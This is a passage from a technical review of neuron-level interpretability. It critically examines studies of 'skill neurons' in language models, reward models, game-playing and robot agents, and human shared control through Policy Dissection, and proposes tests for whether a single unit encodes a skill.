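
To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons' activations, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared this with adding noise in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster when the skill neurons came first. On the tweet task, accuracy also fell more when the order came from the two film-review tasks than when it came from unrelated tasks, which suggests that similar tasks depend on similar neurons.

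Part of the dispute over selectivity may come from how researchers measure it. In the same experiment, the researchers ranked RoBERTa's neurons by the selectivity formula of Morcos and colleagues and found that the top neurons mattered no more than random ones. The top neurons ranked by predictivity mattered far more.

In another experiment, the researchers let only the top 2% of neurons vary in the upper nine layers, held the rest at their baselines, and tuned the prompts for this smaller model. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. They don't report results for a random 2% of neurons, which would be a useful comparison.

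Wang and colleagues show that single neurons predict the answer and that the model depends on the top-ranked neurons as a set. They do not show that the model depends on any single neuron, so their conclusion that skill neurons encode the skills the tasks require goes further than their evidence. A neuron as accurate as the whole model might only reflect the combined activity of many other neurons, and removing it might then barely affect the model's performance.

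### Later studies point to sets

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, raised and lowered one neuron's activation in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct word. Within a moderate range, the relation was close to a straight line for more than 90% of neurons in six of the seven models. The slope of that line is the neuron's empirical gradient, which is positive when raising the activation makes the word more likely.

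They then used a faster estimate of these slopes to predict answers. Each neuron has a slope towards every answer option, and on training questions some neurons consistently have their highest (or lowest) slope towards the correct one. They answered new questions by taking a vote across the most consistent neurons. In the language model Llama 2 7B, the vote was most accurate with 256 neurons or fewer on 17 of the 21 tasks for which they list a size. Five tasks, including the detection of toxic text, needed at most eight. Three tasks that draw on factual or commonsense knowledge needed more than 256, as did sorting news by topic.

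The model has 352,256 such neurons, so a good vote needs only a tiny share of them, though many more than 256 may carry the information. When Zhao and colleagues split the ranking into sets of 64, accuracy fell only gradually from the top set to the bottom, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat guessing. This resembles the pooled evidence described earlier, where many different groups would serve equally well. Classifiers that took combinations of neurons into account also did better than the simple vote. The study supports the idea of largely interchangeable sets of skill neurons, although a single neuron might be enough for a few of the easiest tasks.

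The slopes also depend heavily on the answer words. On a task with the answers "yes" and "no", 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for the two words. When two words share nearly all the probability, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, so opposite signs are almost inevitable. The selected neurons predicted much less accurately when the researchers changed the answer words. The vote may therefore partly measure a preference for a word rather than a skill.

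Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, intervened on whole sets of neurons. With their method, NeuronLLM, they looked for "good" neurons that help a model with a task and "bad" ones that hinder it. For each of four multiple-choice tasks, they took five example questions and put the options in three different orders to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the correct option compared with the three wrong ones, and kept the 100 best and the 100 worst neurons.

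To damage performance, they set good neurons to zero and doubled the activations of bad ones. To improve it, they did the reverse. Each intervention changed 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 2 7B. On average, the first lowered the model's accuracy by 51% of its original value, and the second raised it by 17%. Changing random neurons had almost no effect. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they tried eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best result for each method.

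Some neurons appeared in the sets for all four tasks, and changing them affected every task. They may have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with any of the four skills. When the researchers excluded these shared neurons and tried to damage performance, changing the remaining neurons mostly affected their own task. Other neurons helped one task and hindered another, so a neuron that is "good" for one task may not be good for others. Li and colleagues provide evidence for sets of about 100 neurons, but not for any single neuron.

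In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) mainly examined overlap between tasks. They tested two models that process both images and text, LLaVA and Qwen, on four tasks that used the same 12,000 photographs. For each task, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the correct output, then masked the top 1% and tested the models on photographs not used for the ranking. LLaVA's scores fell by an average of 18% of their original value across the tasks, and Qwen's by 22%. Masking the same number of random neurons lowered the scores by 1% and 2%, respectively.

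Many neurons were in the top 1% for more than one task. Wang, Hu and Jiang therefore masked neurons that were specific to one task separately from those that several tasks shared. In LLaVA, the scores fell by these percentages:

| Task | Neurons specific to the task | Most damaging shared group | Random neurons, as many as in the shared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.2% |
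| Reading text in the image | 6.5% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Writing captions | 6.2% | 14.3% | −1.1% |
| Matching captions to images | 2.7% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The shared groups seem more important than the specific ones, but the comparison favours them because the table shows the most damaging of seven possible shared groups for each task and the only specific group. The groups may also differ in size. The random control is a fairer comparison, and it leaves little doubt that the shared neurons matter. This study therefore also supports looking for sets of neurons, and it shows that a set needed for one task may be needed for another.

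Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found similar sharing in reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training uses those scores to improve the language model. Like the critic in the drawer example, it scores behaviour but doesn't produce it. They trained some reward models to prefer helpful answers, some to prefer harmless ones and some to do both. For each objective, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation.

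The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness had an IoU of about 50%. Two random sets of 10% would have an IoU of about 5%, but Tanwar and Atanasova used a stricter baseline, drawing random neurons in the same proportions from each layer as in the real sets. This gave an IoU of 30%. The selected neurons must therefore be concentrated in certain layers, and the 5% baseline would have made their overlap look much more remarkable. In the models with both objectives, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

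Tanwar and Atanasova also argue that the neurons for one objective suppress the other. When they removed harmlessness neurons from the harmless models, average accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tasks but rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. A simpler explanation is that the damage just made the models' judgements more random, which would move accuracy towards 50% on the many tasks with two options. Two results fit this explanation. After removal, the harmless models' accuracy rose from about 18% to 35% on one easy helpfulness test and fell from 97% to 73% on a test of refusing unsafe requests. The evidence that these neurons matter as a set is sound, but the evidence about what they do is weaker.

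### Predicting an answer and being able to give it

A network can contain the information for a task without being able to do the task. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a model must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Llama 2 7B scored 52.4%, while a classifier using its neurons' activations, like the one Wang and colleagues used, scored 82.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 50.0% and 86.0%.

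An accuracy of exactly 50.0% suggests that the model gave the same answer to almost every question. The neurons' activations predicted the correct answer, but this information hardly affected the model's output. The model may have a hidden skill that a better prompt would bring out, but until something does, it cannot use this information to answer correctly.

In classification, a model that has recognised a concept only has to turn that information into a word. In a control task such as opening a drawer, one correct output isn't enough, and the agent also has to correct its errors along the way. It may detect that the gripper has slipped and still be unable to recover.

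The sentiment of a review is fixed before the model reads it, so the model's neurons can predict the sentiment but can't change it. But an agent's success depends on its own actions, so a neuron might predict success because it helps cause it, because it responds to conditions that favour success, or because it responds to the result.

### Four meanings of "encodes a skill"

If a skill is an ability to bring about a particular result by acting, the claim that a unit encodes drawer-opening can mean at least four things:

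| Meaning | When the unit is active | What forcing it to be active might do |
|---|---|---|
| It detects a state that the skill needs | When the gripper is at the handle | Make the arm pull before it has reached the handle |
| It drives a movement | When the arm pulls back | Make the arm pull back wherever it is |
| Its activity goes along with success | More in successful episodes than in failed ones | Possibly nothing |
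| It switches on a routine | From the first approach until the drawer is open | Make the arm go to the handle, grip it and pull |

A single unit can fit several of these descriptions. A unit that drives pulling will usually also be more active in successful episodes, because the arm must pull to open the drawer. Association with success is therefore the least specific of the four descriptions. Studies of agents have looked for units that detect features of the state, units that change behaviour when researchers stimulate or remove them, and units whose activity tracks success, so their results do not all support the same meaning of "skill neuron".

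The last meaning in the table is closest to the ordinary idea of a skill, but it raises the question of how a unit could keep a routine going. The drawer agent's policy network has no memory and computes all its activations afresh from the 39 inputs at every step. Forcing a unit high for one step changes one action, and the routine will continue only if that action moves the arm into a state from which the policy would open the drawer anyway. Otherwise the unit has to stay active throughout the routine. In a recurrent network, which carries activations over from step to step, a brief pulse could be enough.

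### Tests for a skill unit

One could test such a claim on an agent trained on three tasks: opening a drawer, pressing a button and opening a window. Extra inputs would specify the task, and all three objects would be within reach. An agent that only opens drawers would be a poor subject, since forcing a unit's activation high could hardly make it open drawers more often. A convincing drawer-opening unit would have to pass six tests.

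**Prediction on held-out episodes.** The unit's activation should predict whether the agent is opening the drawer in episodes that researchers did not use to choose the unit. Suppose they average the activation of each of 2,304 hidden neurons within each of ten episodes, five of which succeeded. For an unrelated neuron, the chance that all the successes rank above all the failures, or all below, is 2 in 252, so about 18 neurons would separate success from failure perfectly by luck. On ten new episodes, again with five successes, the expected number that do so again in the same direction is only 0.07. Researchers have to hold out whole episodes because neighbouring time steps are almost identical.

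**Loss on ablation.** With the unit removed, the agent should open the drawer much less often. If the unit's output is rarely zero, replacing it with its average disrupts the network less than setting it to zero. Researchers should also try removing similar units together, in case they are redundant copies.

**Production on stimulation.** When the agent is instructed to press the button, forcing the unit to a high value should make the agent open the drawer instead. The forced value should be one the unit often reaches by itself, because an extreme value can put the network in a state that never normally occurs, and the resulting behaviour may have little to do with the unit's usual role.

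Removing the unit should have little effect on the agent's other skills, like pressing the button and opening the window. If those skills also get worse, the unit may serve something general, such as moving the arm at all.

The unit's effects should be larger than those of random units from the same layer with similar activity. The probability that a unit would have a larger effect than all 99 such controls by chance is 1%. Matching by layer can make a large difference, as in Tanwar and Atanasova, where the overlap baseline rose from about 5% to 30% once it took layers into account.

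**Recurrence across training runs.** Agents trained from different random starting weights should also have such a unit. It will be in a different place each time, so researchers must identify it by its behaviour. A single agent could have a skill unit even if no other agent did, but recurrence matters for the broader claim that training tends to produce such units. Wang and colleagues' five trials do not test this, because they retrained the prompts but used the same RoBERTa each time.

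### A drawer-opening unit and its imitators

A unit that triggers the drawer-opening skill would pass all six tests. The table compares it with two units that do something simpler: one is active whenever the drawer is open, and the other makes the arm pull back.

| Test | Drawer-opening switch | "Drawer is open" detector | "Pull back" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Passes | Passes | Passes only in part, if other tasks use the same movement |
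| Ablation | Passes | Usually fails | Passes |
| Stimulation | Passes | Fails | Fails unless the gripper already holds the handle |
| Other skills | Passes | Passes | Fails if other tasks use the same movement |
| Random control | Passes | Passes for prediction, usually fails for ablation | Passes for ablation |
| Recurrence | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |

The detector does surprisingly well. It predicts success almost perfectly, and it easily passes the test on other skills because the drawer stays shut while the agent presses the button. It would probably also recur across agents, since every agent receives the handle's position and can use a signal for when to stop pulling.

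Ablation is less clear-cut. The detector becomes active only once the drawer is open, so removing it can't prevent the opening. But if the policy uses it to decide when to stop, an agent without it might pull too far or lose its grip. These errors wouldn't lower the success rate if the drawer only has to reach its target at some point in the episode. If it must still be there at the end, they could, and the detector could then pass the ablation test too.

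Stimulation distinguishes a neuron that detects an open drawer from one that makes the arm open it. If researchers force the detector's activation high while the drawer is shut, the policy receives a false signal that the task is done, and the arm is more likely to stop than to start pulling, if it responds at all. Forcing a real drawer-opening switch high would make the arm more likely to start pulling.

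Using only activations from before the drawer opens also identifies the detector, with less work. The detector is inactive during that period in every episode, so it can't predict success. This doesn't help with a unit that detects an earlier stage, such as "the handle is moving", because that unit would still predict success a moment ahead without causing it.

A harder case is a unit that passes on the input for "the task is to open the drawer". It would be active only in drawer episodes. Removing it could leave the agent with no signal for which task to perform, and forcing it high could make the agent open the drawer when it should be pressing the button. If the network had only one such unit, that unit could pass all six tests, even though everything the agent has learned about reaching, gripping and pulling might be elsewhere in the network.

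## Units in agents that detect features of the state

Trained agents contain units much like the hypothetical "drawer is open" detector in the last section. Their activations follow some feature of the state, such as the strength of a hand of cards or whether a landing leg is touching the ground. It is harder to establish how such a unit relates to the agent's skill, and sometimes whether training produced it.

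### Cards and a lunar lander

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied Mu and Andreas's search for formulas to three reinforcement-learning agents, one that played Blackjack and two that landed a simulated spacecraft. The Blackjack agent and one of the landers were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of every available action and take the one with the highest estimate. These estimates control behaviour directly, unlike those of a critic used only in training. The other lander could vary its engine power continuously and used PPO, which trains an actor and a critic.

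Every network had layers of 64 neurons, and Jiang and colleagues examined the second hidden layer. They sampled 10,000 states, counted a neuron as active when its activation was above 0, and looked for the highest-IoU formula of up to five concepts. They skipped neurons that were active in at most 5% of the states.

A state in Blackjack consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The agent either takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick"), and it loses if its total goes above 21. Each concept was a single value, such as "the total is 17". The table shows four of the neurons:

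| Neuron | Best formula | IoU | IoU if always active | Weight to stick | Weight to hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.078 | −0.189 |

Each weight is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the estimated value of an action. The column "IoU if always active" is an added baseline that gives the score of a neuron active in every state. It assumes that the states are freshly dealt hands from an endless deck, so the true figures may differ somewhat.

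Neuron 28 looks like a real detector of high totals, since 0.92 is far above its baseline. When the agent holds 20 and the dealer shows a 9, its activation is 2.044. This adds 2.044 × 0.371 = 0.76 to the value of sticking and 2.044 × 0.157 = 0.32 to the value of hitting. The neuron therefore favours sticking by 0.44, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Its exact boundary is less certain because the formula lists five totals, the maximum, so the search could not have returned "16 to 21" even if it matched better.

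Neuron 6 has nearly the same IoU as neuron 28, but the score means much less. Its formula is made of negations, so it is true of most hands, and a neuron that was always active would score 0.88 with it. Neuron 6 seems to switch off for many hands of 9, 10 or 11, because for an always-active neuron the search would have returned "the total is not 4", with an IoU of 0.99. But an IoU of 0.89 allows mismatches on about a tenth of all hands, and only an eighth of hands total 9, 10 or 11. If we treat the neuron's inactivity as the signal for those three totals, the IoU is at most about 0.56.

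The lander's state gives its position, speed, angle, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. Neuron 19 matched "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground". Neuron 41 was active when the craft was nearly upright and its left leg was off the ground, and neuron 21 combined rightward speed with a condition on position. These neurons are all in one layer and cannot affect one another, so when Jiang and colleagues describe them as a hierarchy that runs from basic detection to strategic control, "hierarchy" can only refer to the length of the formulas.

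### Changing the hand

To check their labels, Jiang and colleagues changed the input so that a neuron's formula became false. When they changed a total of 20 to 14, the activation of neuron 28 fell from 2.044 to −1.030 and the agent hit instead of sticking. Changing a total of 6 to 17 switched neuron 13 off, and changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 switched neuron 17 off. In both cases the agent stuck instead of hitting.

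The fall in activation supports the label, but the change of action is very little evidence about the neuron, because any competent player would stick on 20 and hit on 14. A new hand also changes the input to every other neuron. Changing the hand from 6 to 17 should switch neuron 13 off and neuron 28 on, and both changes favour sticking, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

One would have to leave the hand at 20 and set only neuron 28 to zero. The agent would probably still stick. Hitting on 20 loses in 12 of 13 draws, so its value is at most −11/13, or about −0.85, while sticking on 20 against a 9 has a positive value. If the network's estimates are roughly accurate, the gap between the two values is more than 0.85, and neuron 28 accounts for only 0.44 of it.

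The validation on the lander has the same problem. Neuron 5 has a complicated formula that includes "the horizontal position is not between −0.25 and 0". Jiang and colleagues made the formula false by moving the craft from 0.27 to −0.24. The activation fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent fired the main engine instead of the left one. They did not also run the sharper test of moving the craft slightly further left, to −0.26, which should make the neuron active again according to the formula. It seems more likely that the activation would stay low, which would mean the neuron responds to being right of centre and the formula is only an approximation.

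Jiang and colleagues do not report what an untrained network would score. It could be quite a lot, because the features they look for are close to the network's inputs. Suppose that a neuron with random weights happens to compute

activation = player's total − 2 × dealer's card.

For freshly dealt hands, this neuron has an IoU of 0.76 with "the dealer does not show 8, 9 or 10". Trained neuron 13 scores only slightly higher, at 0.79. Neurons in the second layer mix many such sums, so their scores could be higher or lower, but 0 is clearly the wrong baseline. Repeating the search on a few untrained networks would take little work.

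### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared trained networks with early and untrained ones. AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement, playing against itself without human games. Its network has 20 blocks, each with 256 channels over the 64 squares of the board, which gives 16,384 activations per block. They trained linear probes after every block, at many points during training, for well over a hundred concepts. These ranged from "the opponent's queen can be captured" to the score that another chess program, Stockfish 8, gives a position. They also trained probes directly on the board input, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of concepts.

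These controls separate what the network has learned from what is already in its input. A probe can read the number of pieces on each side from the input, and from every block even before training. By contrast, probes predicted Stockfish's score very poorly early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps they explained more than 75% of its variance from the tenth block on. In a second training run, concepts appeared at much the same times and in much the same blocks, but this does not show that the same individual channels recur.

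McGrath and colleagues found that their probes succeeded using only a small fraction of the activations, and they take this as a sign that channels specialise. However, the probes had an L1 penalty, so the small number of activations is partly a result of the method.

They also examined single activations, each belonging to one channel at one square. Across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games, they measured how each activation varied with the presence of every piece on every square. In the first block, some activations at the central square e4 increased when a bishop or queen stood on a diagonal through that square. Another responded to three pieces standing side by side on d3, e3 and f3. It also seemed to respond to rooks on a1 and a8. Those squares are too far away to affect it at that stage of the network, but the three pieces mostly stand like that in the opening, when the rooks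 have not yet moved.

Changing the position by hand does not easily remove such correlations. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one cannot change "the queen can be captured" without changing other concepts too. They present their probes as evidence of correlation, not causation.

Later studies of chess networks have mostly looked for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts without using human labels, and four leading grandmasters studied chess puzzles built from those concepts. Other studies use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few of the many features active at a time. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for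 Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), such methods have recovered the locations of pieces, and related methods have found tactical concepts.

Whether a search finds a feature also depends on the depth of the layer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network. In AlphaZero, threats and differences in material were easiest to read in early blocks and much harder to read in later ones. A search of only the last layers would miss these features, although the earlier blocks may well have used them to choose a move.

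### Four objects in the same channels

A search for one detector per concept can fail even when the concepts are easy to find, as one maze agent shows. The agent was trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to play Heist, a game from the Procgen collection of randomly generated video games. It must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. Its small network has five convolutional layers.

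Researchers placed the agent in a T-shaped maze, had it walk one fixed path, and recorded its activations with each of the four objects in turn at the end of the path. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for the blue key, the green key and the other two objects, but at different levels. Along the path, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way whichever object was at the end, with an average correlation of 0.96 in the third layer and 0.93 in the fourth.

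An IoU score would describe such a channel badly, because a single threshold splits the four levels into two sets. The label might be "red key or gem", and a slightly different threshold would give a different label. As with the tense neuron, it makes more sense to say the channel encodes one variable with several values.

That variable may be progress through the game rather than the type of object, because the order of collection is fixed in ordinary play and the next object therefore also indicates how far the game has progressed. In one channel of the fourth layer, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected the objects. The channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. This channel could be described as encoding the remaining work, and a search for units whose activity increases with progress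 might well select it.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the third and fourth layers to check whether the shared channels were just a result of superposition. The autoencoders did not find a separate feature for each object either. One would expect this if the objects differ mainly by their level along the same directions, because an autoencoder separates directions, not levels. Adding a constant to a whole layer also made the agent go for a different key, so the levels seem to matter for its behaviour.

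In the first layer, by contrast, five channels each identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. The network therefore has fairly specialised detectors near the input and shared channels deeper in the network. An earlier study of a maze agent with only one goal, a piece of cheese, found channels devoted to the cheese, so sharing may depend on how many goals the agent has. Both results come from small networks in single games, and most of the Heist results come from one saved version of the agent.

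### Keeping time without a clock unit

Some features of the state, such as how much time has passed, are not in the current input. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to measure an interval and reproduce it. Two signals flashed on a screen, 10 to 100 frames apart. The agent then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target, and received a reward if its wait was close enough to the original interval.

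One agent had a recurrent network with 128 hidden units and learned the task almost perfectly. Deverett and colleagues summarised the units by their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most of their joint variation. This component rose steadily between the two signals, then fell, returning to its starting value when the time was up. It clearly tracks time, but it combines all 128 units, so the result does not show whether one unit would be enough.

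Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose recurrent part kept its random initial weights, and it learned the task just as well. The trained parts of that network probably read the elapsed time from units that training did not change. A timing signal in an agent's units therefore does not by itself show that the agent learned to produce it.

A third agent had no memory, and its timing was less accurate but still surprisingly good. It used the position of its gaze to track elapsed time. After the first signal it moved its gaze along a fixed path, and at the second signal it turned onto another path that led to the target. In this agent, a unit that seemed to detect elapsed time might only detect where the agent was looking.

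### Raw coordinates and sparse features in robots

Larger robot policies allow a direct comparison between individual units and learned features. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models normally learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the results do not directly apply to agents that learn from reward. An imitator may copy a movement without needing to learn which situations lead to success.

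Ahmed and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as the layer has coordinates. A feature received a name, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next", if the named fact was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. They then tested the name on attempts that had played no part in choosing it. They applied the same rule to the layer's raw coordinates and to random directions. The table shows how many concepts had a name that passed on the held-out attempts:

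| Policy and task | Sparse features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 per task | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |

For LingBot-VLA, the ranges come from two separately trained autoencoders and from counting positive and negative coordinate values separately. In OpenVLA, no raw coordinate received a name that held up in testing. With shuffled labels, no coordinate or autoencoder feature received such a name in any test with reported counts, so these names are not just luck.

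The sparse features clearly do better than the raw coordinates, but the comparison favors them. There are four times as many sparse features, so each concept has more chances of a match, and the raw coordinates are read from the running total between layers, whose axes have no special status. Neurons inside the feed-forward layers are a fairer comparison, and their results are mixed. In OpenVLA, they matched no concepts. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, they matched 6 to 8 concepts per task, against 7 to 10 for the sparse features at the same layers. Nearly all the concepts that neurons matched held at every position in the planned sequence of actions. For decisions about one particular step, the neurons matched one concept and the sparse features matched six.

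A feature's name can also suggest too much, because the feature only has to be active in 5% of the cases where its concept is true. Like the butterfly neuron in AlexNet, it can be active almost only when the concept is true and still miss most examples.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested untrained copies of two policies. An autoencoder trained on an untrained OpenVLA produced no feature names that held up. For π0.5 on a real robot, they scored linear probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. In the part of the model that produces movements, the probes scored 0.51 without training and above 0.99 with it. In the part that processes images and text, they scored 0.87 without training and 0.998 with it, because the camera image and the robot's joint readings already contain much of the information the probes need. Without the untrained copy for comparison, a score of 0.87 might look like good evidence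 of a learned detector.

### Recognising a situation and handling it

In Blackjack, detecting the right features is most of the skill. The state is three numbers and there are two actions, so a network that distinguishes high totals from low ones and weak dealer cards from strong ones needs only a few weights to play well. Neuron 28 can therefore look like a unit for the skill of sticking at the right time, although it may only detect a high total.

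AlphaZero offers some evidence that detecting features and playing well develop together. Its estimates of who will win began to depend on material after about 16,000 training steps, and on king safety and mobility from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared games between saved versions of the network before seeing these results. He found that the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and that the one at 32,000 valued them well but underestimated attacks on the king. This fits the idea that better concepts lead to better play, though both could also improve simply because training continues.

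The real robot often failed at its tasks even though its policy had nearly all the information about the situation that Ahmed and colleagues looked for. It failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. On held-out attempts, probes on the policy's image-and-text part recognised the state of the arm, the hand and the objects with a median AUC of 0.998 for the stove task and 0.992 for the cup task.

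A unit's label also does not reliably predict what the unit makes the agent do. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a π0.5 feature to stay active in simulation, the arm moved in the opposite direction to the one the feature was named for.

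## Units in agents that change behaviour when stimulated or removed

Stimulating or removing a unit can reveal what it makes an agent do, but stimulation has produced more striking results. A simulated two-legged robot that had learned only to move forward did a backflip when researchers forced the outputs of a few of its hidden units.

### Matching units to movements

The backflip comes from Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*. They took the idea from neuroscientists who stimulated parts of the motor cortex of primates with electricity and recorded which movements followed. Policy Dissection works on a finished agent and needs no retraining:

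1. Run the agent for five episodes. At every time step, record the output of every hidden unit and several attributes of the movement, such as speed, yaw (the direction the robot faces) and pitch (how far it tips forward or back).
2. Turn each recording into a spectrogram, which gives the power of the signal at each frequency in each stretch of time. A stretch lasts 64 steps, and a new one starts every 16 steps.
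3. Compare every unit with every attribute by adding up, over all stretches and frequencies, (power in the unit − power in the attribute)². For each attribute, the unit with the smallest average discrepancy is its "motor primitive".
4. Measure how far the unit and the attribute are out of step at one frequency, as an angle p between −π and π, and compute ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π.
5. To change the attribute, overwrite the unit's output with the constant v = cρ for some time. The researchers usually find a good c by trying several values.

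If the unit and the attribute rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a positive output should increase the attribute. If they move in opposite directions, p is π and ρ is −1, so a negative output should increase it.

The rule for the sign does not fit well with another of Li and colleagues' assumptions, that a forced unit sets the rate at which the attribute changes. In a regular gait, speed rises and falls in waves, and its rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of it. A unit that controlled this rate in the assumed way would therefore have p = π/2 and ρ = 0, and the rule would give no sign at all. (The choice of frequency is also odd. They call it the predominant one, but their formula picks the frequency at which the two spectrograms differ most, which may be a misprint.)

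The matching step can also go wrong, because the published formula doesn't put units and attributes on a common scale. Suppose an attribute has a power of 0.1 at one frequency and none elsewhere. A unit that follows it perfectly at twice the amplitude has four times the power, 0.4, and a discrepancy of 0.3² = 0.09. A unit that is always zero has a discrepancy of 0.1² = 0.01, so the method would choose the silent unit. Rescaling the signals first would prevent this. The method also returns a best unit for every attribute, however poor the match, and doesn't check whether that unit matches other attributes.

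A unit may match an attribute well only because it passes on one of the agent's inputs. The driving agent receives its own speed as an input, and the four-legged robot receives its yaw and pitch, so a unit that only passed on one of these readings would match the attribute almost perfectly. Forcing that unit would give the rest of the network a false reading, which can also steer a robot. For example, if the robot normally corrects its course, a false signal that it has turned left should make it turn right.

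The direction of the response can help to tell a command from a false reading. Li and colleagues made a car brake by forcing a negative value on the unit that was positively related to speed. Because the car's training rewarded driving fast, a false reading of low speed would more likely have made it accelerate. This unit therefore behaves like a command. The unit they used to change lanes is harder to classify. They matched it to the distance from the side of the road, and a car that keeps its distance from the edge would also change position if that reading were wrong.

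### One unit per attribute, several per behaviour

Policy Dissection assigns one unit to each attribute, so a motor primitive looks like a focused neuron. For most behaviours, the researchers then force several of these units at once:

| Agent | Behaviour | Attributes whose units they force |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (simulated four-legged robot) | Spinning | Yaw rate |
| A1 (four-legged robot) | Stopping | Speed, and pitch to prevent a forward roll |
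| BipedalWalker (simulated two-legged walker) | Front flip | Upward speed and pitch |
| Cassie (two-legged robot) | Jumping | Knee force and forward speed |
| Cassie | Backflip | Height, pitch and knee force |

The backflip may need a fourth unit. If Cassie's knees push with unequal force, the robot starts to roll sideways, and the researchers can cancel this by forcing the unit for roll. They also choose when the forcing ends, since Cassie would otherwise keep flipping.

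These units are a group only in a loose sense, because each has its own effect. Cassie can produce the component movements of a backflip, but the researchers worked out which ones to combine and when to stop. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network represents a backflip anywhere. In terms of the four meanings of "encodes a skill", a motor primitive drives a movement rather than switching on a routine.

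Li and colleagues also assume from the start that each attribute has one corresponding unit, and they take the best match. If ten units carried yaw rate, the method would still return only one of them, and forcing that one might be enough to turn the robot.

### Driving with a human at the keyboard

In the main experiment, agents learned to drive on 50 simulated maps with an average of two other cars. The researchers tested them on 20 new maps with an average of six cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A person watched and could make the car brake or change lanes by pressing a key, which forced the corresponding unit. In another condition, the person took over the steering and throttle directly. The cost in the table counts the time steps with a collision.

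| Driver | Reached the destination | Cost per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | – |
| PPO agent, human forces units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| PPO agent, human takes over the controls | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Soft actor-critic agent alone | 75% | 5.75 | – |
| Soft actor-critic agent, human forces units | 95% | 0.80 | 2.9 |
| Soft actor-critic agent, human takes over the controls | 90% | 0.42 | 26.5 |
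| Human alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

A human driving alone also reached the destination 95% of the time, so the agent did not need any hidden skill of avoiding obstacles. The person recognised the danger and chose the response. The units provided a way to carry it out, and they did so well enough that a few key presses replaced about 30 steps of manual driving. (Part of that difference comes from the counting, because a forced unit stays forced after the key press.)

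The results for the four-legged robot are similar. It had learned to run forward over bumpy ground and received no information about its surroundings. In a forest of obstacles, it covered an average distance of 6.6 by itself and 16.9 when a person steered it by forcing its units for yaw rate and speed. An agent that had a camera and had trained among the obstacles covered 18.6.

Li and colleagues also tested how precisely one unit can control a movement. They used ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose policy receives a turning command as an input. They set this command to zero and let an automatic controller adjust the yaw unit instead. The robot followed a target heading about as accurately as it did with the normal command, but responded slightly more slowly. Because this policy had learned to follow a turning command, the unit may simply pass that command on. Part of the accuracy is also due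 to the controller, which kept correcting errors.

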